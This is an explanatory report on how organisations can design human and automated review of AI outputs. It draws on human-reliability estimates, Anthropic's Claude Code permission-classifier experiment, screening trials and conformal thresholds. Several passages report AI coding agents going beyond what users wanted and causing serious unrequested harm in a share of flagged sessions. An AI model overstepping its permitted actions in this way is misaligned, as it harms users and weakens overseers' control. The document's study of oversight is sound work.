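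Reviewing an AI output is more like checking another person's work than answering an alarm. In their draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Swain and Guttmann (1980) estimated how often people checking someone else's work miss an error.

| Type of check | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
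| Routine check without written material | 20% |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a separate measurement | 1% |
| Second check of the same routine work | 50% |

Swain and Guttmann had no measurements from nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their own experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects and did worst when defects were rare. For a routine check without written material, they thought the true miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, report that an independent test found the handbook's overall method reasonably accurate, although critics fault methods of that generation for neglecting context and organisation. The ranking of the estimates is more useful than their exact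 values. A checker who takes a separate measurement does far better than one who only looks, and a second routine checker adds little. If the first checker misses 10% of errors and the second misses half of those, the two together would miss 5%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Swain and Guttmann advise giving no credit for a third checker.

The estimates also assume that the check takes place as planned. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a part and watch the meter on the wrench while an assembler applied it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be and then looked over the assembler's shoulder. The assembler looked back at the inspector instead of at the meter, and after a while the inspector approved the work. An analyst who assumed that the inspector caught 90% of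 errors would have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten. A reviewer who asks the AI for the right answer and then checks its output against that answer makes the same mistake.

### Maintenance and false alarms

Automatic trips depend on people too, because people install, test and repair them. *SIL 3 SIL 2 and Unicorns* (2019) argues that a plant is very unlikely to get the hundredfold or thousandfold reduction in risk expected from such trips unless it accounts for human error. In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 5% chance that a maintenance worker forgets to restore an untagged valve, and a 90% chance that the supervisor fails to notice. If closing the valve cuts off a trip's only sensor, each such job has a 4.5% chance of leaving the trip useless. A SIL 3 trip would then perform like a SIL 1 trip. Software has similar weaknesses. For example, someone may switch off a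 filter for a test and forget to switch it back on.

The main argument for relying on a person is that automatic systems also act when nothing is wrong. Bridges and colleagues call an operator's response a great safeguard because a person can diagnose a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. Avoiding such shutdowns can make the plant safer as well as save money. In the overfilled vessel example, start-ups are one of the two causes of accidents, and every needless shutdown leads to another start-up.

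An operator who can dismiss a false alarm can also dismiss a real one, and is more likely to if most alarms are false. Engineers can reduce false shutdowns without involving a person, such as by installing three sensors and requiring two of them to agree. Operators have the greatest advantage when they can observe something that no sensor detects, such as a leaking pipe. Many plants use both safeguards in sequence. An alarm sounds early enough for the operator to find the cause, and an automatic system shuts the process down if the danger keeps growing.

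### A direct comparison on an AI agent

Anthropic has compared how people and an automated check handle the same dangerous actions by an AI system. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. The company then built a classifier, an AI model that reads each proposed action and blocks it if it looks dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a 97% approval rate and describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers.

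The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The researchers gave the same commands to the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
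|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If the two checks had been independent, testers would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

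More suspicious testers would have caught more dangerous commands, but they would also have blocked many more safe ones. The experiment did not measure false alarms, so any estimate has to use figures from elsewhere. In normal work, where most requests are probably for safe commands, users reject 3% of requests. If the testers' false alarm rate was also 3%, their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones (d′) was only about 0.8. To match the classifier's catch rate of 89%, they would have had to reject about two-thirds of all safe commands. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

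The experiment probably underestimates what a careful user can do. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no projects of their own to lose and little background knowledge to help them spot a bad command. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it promotes the classifier partly because it lets the agent work for longer without interruption. The result also depends on the commands chosen. Of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, an earlier version of the classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to, which the user is better placed to judge.

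Evidence from real work points in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

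Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment neither supports nor contradicts this advice, because it tested people approving a stream of mostly routine commands, not an engineer who knows the system spending ten minutes on one planned change. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Some will have changed their minds about what they wanted, but people clearly pay more attention to a plan than to the individual commands that carry it out. An organisation could therefore have people approve the plan and leave the routine commands to the classifier.

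People may turn off a check that interrupts them too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests, so for those users the realistic alternative to the classifier was no check.

### When adding a person lowers accuracy

The testers' approvals added almost nothing to the classifier, and a person can even make a good system's results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

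The outcome depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI did, adding a person tended to lower performance. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who overruled the AI therefore introduced four more errors than they corrected for every 100 reviews. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when the AI has got it wrong.

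The type of task mattered too. Humans and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between given options, as most reviewers do. Results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, though there were far fewer experiments on these.

The same thing can happen in medicine. In a randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone, with prompts written by the researchers, scored 92%. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the physicians, who often did not adopt its answers. But the case summaries contained all the relevant facts, so the physicians could not benefit from one of their main advantages, being able to examine patients and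 ask them further questions.

These studies measure average accuracy, which is only part of what matters for safety. A reviewer who makes four routine answers worse but stops one fatal overdose is worth having. Most of the studies also let people replace the AI's answer with their own. An organisation can limit the harm from bad corrections by letting reviewers stop an output and send it for a second opinion, but not replace it themselves.

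### A procedure for choosing

The choice should start from a specific danger, such as "the agent deletes customer records", because a single AI system may need different safeguards for different dangers. Five questions are then enough to decide most cases.

1. Can the danger be specified in advance? Try to write a rule that a program could apply, and test it on past cases. If the rule works, automate it. Some outputs even allow a complete automatic check, such as a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can verify. If staff cannot write a rule but agree on which past cases were dangerous, a trained classifier may work, and its miss rate and false alarm rate on real cases will show whether it does. If they disagree even about the cases, a person has to judge.

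2. How fast does the harm unfold? Add up the time a person needs to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it, and compare the total with the time before the damage becomes irreversible. Bridges and colleagues prefer the response to take no more than half of the time available. If live monitoring is too slow, approval before the output takes effect may still work.

3. How often does the decision arise? Frequent decisions favour automation because reviewers' attention fades, but people also lose the skill to deal with a danger that appears once in several years. Human checks work best on decisions that are few enough to get proper attention but regular enough to keep reviewers in practice.

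4. Can the action be undone? If staff can easily restore a file or correct a web page, it may be enough to keep a backup and check some of the outputs later. If the action is irreversible, the check has to come first. For the most serious irreversible actions, the cost of using both safeguards is usually justified.

5. Would a person know anything that the machine does not? Ask the proposed reviewers to name the document, observation or background fact they would use. A nurse might say that the patient looks worse than the readings suggest. If the reviewers can name nothing, a human check will add little.

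Neither a human check nor an automated safety system will work if nobody can specify the danger and the harm would happen too fast for a person to stop. The remaining options are to slow the AI down or take away its power to cause that harm.

### When the automation fails

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX illustrate Bainbridge's point that taking over from a failed machine can demand more skill than usual. The airliner had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and cut power to the motor moving the tail, but it had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

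On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew recovered from this failure. With the help of a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, they cut the power to the motor and flew on to their destination. The next day the same aircraft failed in the same way with a different crew, who did not find the solution, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

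Automating the response was reasonable, since engineers can specify what nose angle is excessive and the danger develops quickly. But Boeing let the system depend on one sensor and relied on the pilots to make up for that. They had seconds to respond instead of 15 minutes, faced several alarms at once, and had never practised handling the fault. By the standards that Bridges and colleagues apply in chemical plants, the pilots' response would have earned no credit. Maintenance also played a part, since Lion Air had recently installed a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. Boeing's redesigned system compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time they indicate a problem, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counteract.

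The table matches safeguards to common combinations of conditions.

| Conditions | Suitable safeguard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rule, and harm within seconds | Automated block that does not depend on a single sensor or program | Shutting down an overheating reactor |
| Clear rule or accurate classifier, and many decisions a day | Automated check of every output | An agent's routine commands |
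| No clear rule, enough time, and a reviewer with outside knowledge | Human approval before the output takes effect | A treatment plan for a patient the doctor has examined |
| Severe and irreversible harm, and few decisions | Automated check followed by a careful human check with separate evidence | Deleting a customer database |
| Minor harm that staff can easily undo | Backups and later checks of a sample | Product descriptions on a website |
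| AI more accurate than the reviewers, who have no extra information | Automated decision, with people monitoring the overall results | Filtering fake hotel reviews |
| No clear rule, and harm too fast for a person | Neither alone: slow the system down or restrict what it can do | An agent with unsupervised control of a power grid |

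## Deciding which outputs a person checks

Most organisations that use human validation have more outputs than their reviewers can read. It is better to rank the possible checks by how much harm each one prevents per minute of work than to read whatever arrives first or looks most suspicious. Either of those approaches can waste most of the reviewers' time.

### The ranking rule

The harm avoided per reviewer minute is:

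chance of error × harm × catch rate ÷ minutes per check

Here "harm" means the damage one error does if nobody catches it. The unit can be money, days of delay or an agreed score, as long as every queue uses the same one.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to summarize meetings, propose changes to patients' medication and edit its software, and its reviewers have a total of 6,000 minutes a week to check the outputs.

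| | Queue A: summaries | Queue B: medication changes | Queue C: code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs per week | 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Chance of error | 1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Harm per error | 10 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Minutes per check | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Harm avoided per minute | 0.035 | 2.5 | 0.17 |

Reviewers first check all 500 medication changes, which takes 3,000 minutes. The remaining 3,000 minutes are enough to check 200 code changes, and nobody checks the summaries. On average, this plan avoids 8,000 units of harm, 7,500 of them by checking medication changes.

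If reviewers spent all their time on code changes, which are wrong most often, they would avoid only 1,000 units. Spending it all on summaries would catch the most errors, about 21 a week compared with six or seven under the plan, but would avoid just 210 units. A manager who judges reviewers by how many errors they catch would therefore push them towards the least useful work.

The rule leaves out the harm that reviewers do when they reject correct outputs. If they wrongly reject 5% of correct summaries, and each such rejection does one unit of harm, the net benefit of checking a summary falls from 0.07 units to about 0.02. If each does 1.5 units, checking does more harm than good.

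In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use almost the same formula, but replace the catch rate with a score for how easily someone could correct the error. They tested it on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by the full formula or by the chance of error alone. But the available evidence was enough to correct 102 of the answers selected by the full formula, and only about 43 of those selected by the chance of error alone.

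The test was a simulation without human reviewers, and blocking a wrong answer that nobody could correct didn't count as a success. The full formula also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they were harder to correct. If reviewers can stop an output without correcting it, the catch rate is the better measure, since a dangerous prescription is worth stopping even when the reviewer doesn't know the right dose.

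### When the harm estimates are wrong

Staff can time their checks and estimate error rates from past work, but their estimates of the harm an error would cause are often little more than guesses. It helps to calculate how wrong a guess would have to be to change which outputs they check.

In the hospital example, medication changes score 15 times as high as code changes. They still rank first unless the true harm of a medication error is below about 333 units, rather than the assumed 5,000. A smaller error in the estimates would move summaries ahead of code changes. If a wrong summary does more than about 48 units of harm, rather than the assumed 10, the remaining 3,000 minutes should go to checking 1,500 summaries.

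A wrong ranking may make little difference to how much harm is avoided. If a wrong summary actually does 100 units of harm, the hospital avoids 8,000 units with its original plan and could have avoided 8,550. If a medication error does only 200 units of harm, the original plan avoids 800 units, while checking only code would have avoided 1,000. Managers can therefore use rough estimates where the scores are far apart and focus their debate on scores that are close.

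### Selecting outputs by the AI's confidence

The scores above are averages for whole queues, but some outputs in a queue are much more likely to be wrong than others. In selective review, a person checks only some outputs, which are chosen by risk, by uncertainty or at random. The most common signal of uncertainty is the AI's own confidence. In the simplest version, outputs with confidence above a threshold skip review, and a person checks the rest.

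The right threshold depends on what an error costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for individual fields in a document, such as the amount on an invoice. A person should check the field if:

chance that it is correct < 1 − chance that it is still wrong after review − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose a review costs $2 and leaves 1% of the reviewed fields wrong. If an error costs $200, a person should check every field that is less than 98% likely to be correct. If an error costs $20, the threshold falls to 89%, and if it costs $2, no field is worth checking. A single threshold for the whole document would be too strict for some fields and too lax for others.

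A threshold also works only if wrong outputs tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a system that met this condition. Staff fully reviewed any page with a field below 0.99 confidence and gave the rest a lighter review. Only 19 of the 2,702 pages above the threshold were wrong, and 97.2% of all wrong pages went to full review. A field's confidence was the lowest probability that the model gave to any fragment of its text. In one of the system's two tasks, the probability of the first fragment alone was little better than chance at separating correct fields from wrong ones.

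*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes an AI system that decides appeals. The system's confidence was almost useless for telling correct decisions from wrong ones. Confidence was high for 70% of the correct decisions and 64% of the wrong ones. Accepting only the high-confidence decisions would have reduced the error rate from 26% to 24%. Anyone planning to use a confidence threshold should make this comparison on past cases first.

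The quality of the confidence signal can matter more than small differences in accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. They aimed to show, with 95% confidence, that the AI and its reviewers together would get at least 76% of cases right.

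| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Share of cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still meet the target | 81% | 68% |

The two systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human work. Based on the published figures, about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

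No one reviewed cases in this study; Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, which looks optimistic for people who have already seen the AI's answer. The size of the gap also depends partly on luck, because each system used a limited set of confidence values, so the threshold could move only in steps. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary.

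When an AI tool doesn't state its confidence in its outputs, reviewers have no basis for choosing which ones to check. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, estimates that people have to review 100% of such a tool's output in financial services work. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut this to 49%, but residual error stayed within the tolerance in only 17 of 20 configurations.

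### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for whether the reviewer would do better than the AI. Learning-to-defer methods train a system to decide this for each case. The ideal rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) sends a case to a person if that person's chance of being right is higher than the AI's confidence.

Suppose the AI is 60% confident about a blurred scan that the radiologist would get right 55% of the time. It is 90% confident about a clear scan, but the radiologist has examined that patient and would be right 97% of the time. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the radiologist would see only the blurred scan, whereas learning to defer would send only the clear one, because the radiologist is more likely than the AI to be right about it.

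The method needs data on how well people handle each type of case, which few organisations have. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that get feedback only on cases people have reviewed. Such a system can learn which cases people handle well, but it cannot learn from its own mistakes on the cases it kept. The benefit of deferring also shrinks when reviewers already have a long queue.

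### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold that keeps errors below a stated limit. The version in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) starts with a calibration set, a collection of past outputs for which the organisation knows the truth. It then uses the lowest confidence threshold at which:

(wrong outputs above the threshold + 1) ÷ (outputs in the calibration set + 1) ≤ limit

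The added 1 on the left covers the case where the next output is wrong and passes. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an example with 300 past problems and a limit of 6.5%. The threshold can let through at most 18 wrong answers, because 19 ÷ 301 is 6.3% and 20 ÷ 301 is 6.6%. The chance that a new answer is wrong and passes without review is then at most 6.3%.

This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too low. It covers only errors in outputs that pass without review, and any errors that reviewers miss add to the total. The limit is also a share of all outputs, so if only half of them pass without review, a limit of 6.5% allows 13% of that half to be wrong.

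Limiting the error rate among the outputs that pass is harder, because a stricter threshold can raise that rate. Suppose 100 outputs pass and five are wrong. If a higher threshold removes 50 correct outputs, the five errors become 10% of the remainder. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the standard method can fail badly in such cases. He proves a looser guarantee, which allows more error when removing one case from the calibration set would move the threshold a long way.

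If an AI is often wrong, no method can meet a strict limit without sending many outputs to people. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum share as:

(error rate − limit) ÷ (1 − limit)

Suppose 24% of a system's outputs are wrong, and the limit on errors among the outputs it releases without a human check is 10%. The system must then hold back at least 15.6% of its outputs for a person to check. Out of 1,000 outputs, 240 are wrong. If the confidence signal were perfect and every output held back were wrong, holding back 156 would leave 84 errors among the other 844. Real confidence signals are imperfect, so the actual share held back will be higher.

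Conformal guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new model version, a redesigned form or a different group of customers can break this assumption. When Kotte applied thresholds to datasets other than the ones used to set them, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 tests. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring recent cases and recalculating the threshold when they drift too far.

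A low error rate in a test does not guarantee a low error rate in use. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a system that assesses the risk of problems in company filings. In a test, it handled 83.2% of filings without review and got 1.94% of those wrong. But its developers did not certify it, because they had too little calibration evidence to prove that the error rate would stay below their limit.

An organisation can set the threshold for review using a sample of an existing batch of outputs instead of past cases. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method in which experts label a random sample of the batch and the results determine the threshold. If the experts are right, the method keeps the error rate of the whole batch below a limit with a chosen probability. With a limit of 5%, it succeeded on three sets of texts labelled by GPT-4o, but experts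 still had to label between 72% and 86% of the texts. A fixed rule of reviewing every text with at least 10% uncertainty required less work on all three sets, but its error rate was about 10% on one and 7% on another.

### Confident errors and random checks

If people check only the outputs an AI is unsure about, they miss the errors it makes with high confidence. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) describes two AI models that matched merchants to database records, with doubtful cases set aside for review. The review queue contained 367 cases. In another 46 cases, both models wrongly concluded that there was no match, and these errors went into the accepted data without review.

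The remedy is to check a random share of the outputs that would otherwise pass unchecked. The hospital in the earlier example needs this too, because its staff never look at the summaries and would not notice if the error rate rose from 1% to 5%. Suppose it sets aside 300 of its 6,000 minutes to check 150 random summaries. It would have to skip 20 code changes and so would prevent about 40 fewer units of harm, half a percent of the total. But reviewers would typically find one wrong summary a week if the error rate were 1%, and about five if it were 5%.

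These checks are mainly useful for showing whether the estimates behind the ranking are still right. A computer should draw the sample, because staff who pick outputs themselves tend to choose the odd or interesting ones. The share sampled can differ between types of output, and the merchant-matching study recommends paying particular attention to accepted "no match" answers. A single sample without errors, especially a small one, does not prove that the other outputs have none.

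Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the estimate. If reviewers catch 70% of wrong outputs and mistakenly reject 5% of correct ones, they reject about 5.7% of all outputs when 1% are wrong, and 5.1% when only 0.1% are wrong. A tenfold difference in the AI's error rate barely changes the number of rejections. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains how to correct for this when both of the reviewers' rates are known. If they are not, a single judgement per output is generally not enough to determine the AI's accuracy. Having an expert check every rejected output before anyone counts it as an error removes most false alarms, but not the errors that reviewers missed.

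### Prioritisation in breast screening

The MASAI trial, the Swedish study of about 106,000 women mentioned earlier, also tested prioritisation. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

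*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI group each went to one radiologist. If the other 10% had two readers, the average was 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, a reduction of 45%. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women found a 44% reduction in reading workload.

The AI group had a higher detection rate (80.5% compared with 73.8%) with much less reading, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The trial cannot show how much of this improvement came from prioritisation, because the radiologists also saw the risk scores and, for higher-risk examinations, the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

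The trial also guarded against confident errors. A radiologist read every examination, even those with the lowest score, and the researchers followed the women to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. These include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers could rule out an increase of 20%, the limit they had set in advance. Organisations whose missed errors do not become apparent later have to look for them by checking a sample of outputs.

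### Sampling to approve a whole batch

Sometimes a person has to decide whether a whole batch of outputs is good enough to use. Factories have long made this decision with acceptance sampling, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories from the 1920s. An inspector checks a random sample and accepts the batch if the number of defects is no higher than a fixed limit. Otherwise, the inspector checks everything or sends the batch back.

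For example, a reviewer could check 200 of 10,000 AI-written summaries and approve the batch if no more than three are wrong. The table gives the chance that a batch passes, assuming the reviewer raises no false alarms.

| True error rate | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 99% |
| 1% | 86% | 95% |
| 3% | 15% | 39% |
| 5% | 1% | 8% |

A batch with an error rate of 5% is about eight times as likely to pass if the reviewer misses 30% of errors. Anyone who copies a sampling plan from a factory handbook should therefore allow for the errors that reviewers miss. Acceptance sampling is also unsuitable for rare errors that do great harm. Two or three of the hospital's 500 medication changes are wrong, and a sample of 50 would usually contain none of them.

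Risk-limiting audits use a similar idea to check elections. People examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong enough evidence that the machine count gave the right winner, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. The statistician Philip Stark proposed the method in 2008, and Colorado introduced it statewide in 2017.

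In one version, the auditors start with a score of 1 and update it with each ballot they sample. Suppose the machines report that Smith beat Jones by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors multiply the score by 1.1 for each ballot for Smith and by 0.9 for each ballot for Jones, and they confirm the result if the score reaches 20. If the election was a tie, the two multipliers average 1, so the score has no tendency to rise, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. The chance is lower still if Jones won. If the reported result is right, the auditors need about 600 ballots on average, however many people voted.

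The auditors read the ballots themselves, not the machine's record of them, so a fault in the machine does not affect their reading. But the audit depends on a complete and genuine set of ballots, and it confirms only who won, not the exact count. Candès and colleagues compare their method to these audits because both collect human judgements until those judgements meet a standard set in advance.

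The same procedure can check a conclusion that an AI draws from many documents. Suppose a company uses AI to sort 50,000 customer comments, and the AI reports that 55% favour a new design and 45% oppose it. Staff could test whether a majority favours the design by reading about 600 random comments without seeing the AI's labels. If the reported split were 50.5% to 49.5%, they would need about 60,000 draws on average, so they might as well read every comment.

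## Setting reviewers' numbers, time and workload

Once an organisation knows which outputs to check first, it has to decide how many reviewers to employ and how long each check should take. A team that is too small either falls behind or checks less carefully. Managers quickly notice a backlog but may not notice careless checking for months.

### Sizing the team

The number of reviewers on duty has to be at least:

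outputs per hour × share reviewed × minutes per check ÷ 60

Suppose an AI system drafts 550 replies to customers an hour, people check 10% of them, and each check takes five minutes on average. That makes 55 checks an hour, which take 275 minutes, or about 4.6 hours of work. Five reviewers can do 60 checks an hour, so they seem to be enough.

Five would be enough if replies arrived at even intervals and every check took exactly five minutes. In practice, several arrive at once, and some take much longer than others to check. Reviewers can't use the minutes they lost in a quiet spell to clear the queue that forms later. For a single queue with random arrivals and random checking times, the mean number of minutes from arrival to the end of the check is:

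60 ÷ (checks the team can do per hour − arrivals per hour)

| Arrivals per hour (capacity 60) | Share of time reviewers are busy | Mean time in the system | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes | 11 |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | 59 |

Increasing arrivals from 55 to 59 adds only 7% to the work but makes the delay five times as long. Reviewers who are idle 8% of the time are already close to the point where delays grow very quickly, though a manager may think they can take on more work.

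The formula treats the team as one very fast reviewer. With five people who each take five minutes, the mean time is about 15 minutes at 55 arrivals an hour and 63 minutes at 59. A sixth reviewer would cut those times to about seven and eight minutes. These figures are long-run averages, so a queue that starts empty each morning would not reach an hour's delay by evening.

The calculation gives the number of people who must be reviewing at any one time, which is lower than the number to employ. If each person can review for only five hours of an eight-hour shift, keeping six people reviewing throughout the shift takes ten employees.

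### Why checks get shorter

If arrivals rise to 66 an hour, five reviewers who spend five minutes on each check fall behind by six replies an hour. They can keep up by cutting each check to about four and a half minutes. They have good reason to, because customers and managers complain about delays, while a missed error may never be discovered. A shorter check also usually leads to the same decision. If 2% of replies are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them is right 98% of the time.

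Reviewers who spend less time on each output miss a larger share of its errors, but they can catch more errors overall because they check more outputs. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that radiologists who read twice as fast are 25% more likely to overlook something. On that estimate, a reviewer who misses 30% of errors at normal speed would miss 37.5% at double speed. If a team had time to check either every output at double speed or half of them at normal speed, the faster checks would catch 62.5% of all errors. The slower checks would catch 35% if the team chose outputs at random, and would catch more than the faster checks only if that half contained more than about 89% of the errors.

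This reasoning fails once checks become too short to be useful. In Faas and colleagues' grading exercise, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. The researchers report that many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark too generously. A manager should decide openly which answers to check, because otherwise each reviewer will decide alone and under pressure.

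### Evidence on workload and accuracy

*Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) studied 5,191 bowel scans that seven radiologists read at two British hospitals. Later tests confirmed a polyp (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 12.3% of patients whose scan was the radiologist's first of the day, but in 7.6% of those whose scan was the fifth or later. Staff may have put some urgent cases first, but both hospitals normally read scans in date order, so the radiologists probably missed more as the day went on.

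Haste does not fully explain the decline in detection. The average time spent on a scan fell from 19.9 to 16.4 minutes at one hospital and stayed the same at the other, yet detection declined similarly at both. Radiologists who spent longer than their colleagues on normal scans found more polyps, but the link was weak.

A much larger study of breast screening found no such decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 specialists read mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England. The share of cancers they caught did not change over 200 cases read without a break. Their time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. A different mix of cases cannot explain these drops, because many pairs of specialists read the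 same cases in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which the number of cancers detected did fall, by 5%, over the first hundred cases in a session. The number of false alarms fell by 19%. Readers in both countries may have required stronger evidence to recall a woman as the session went on. If readers in England started with a very low threshold for recall, this shift would have made them miss few additional cancers.

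The bowel and breast studies probably differ because the tasks differ. A mammogram takes about a minute to read, and experts can often sense an abnormality at first glance. A bowel scan takes 20 or 30 minutes of continuous searching. Checking a long AI-written report or a large code change is more like reading a bowel scan, so the breast-screening results are weak support for giving such reviewers long sessions.

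High volumes are already normal in some hospitals. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* reports that on-call workload rose fourfold between 2006 and 2020. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* describes a French survey in which 80% of 35 radiologists read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, which leaves less than 12 minutes per scan.

### Breaks, caps and rotation

Many workplaces limit how long people may search without a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention rules that require breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. The evidence for such rules is weak. One airport study found no difference in the number of simulated threats detected between screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time and those who could work for up to an hour and rest when they chose.

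Breaks make reviewers less tired, but an employer should not count on them to raise the catch rate. In *Take a break* (2023), Partridge, Taib and colleagues compared 21 mammogram readers who took breaks during a session of almost two hours with 24 who did not. The readers who took breaks reported less fatigue (33% compared with 44%), but both groups judged 87% of cases correctly. The groups came mostly from different hospitals, and the readers knew they were in a study, which may have kept them alert.

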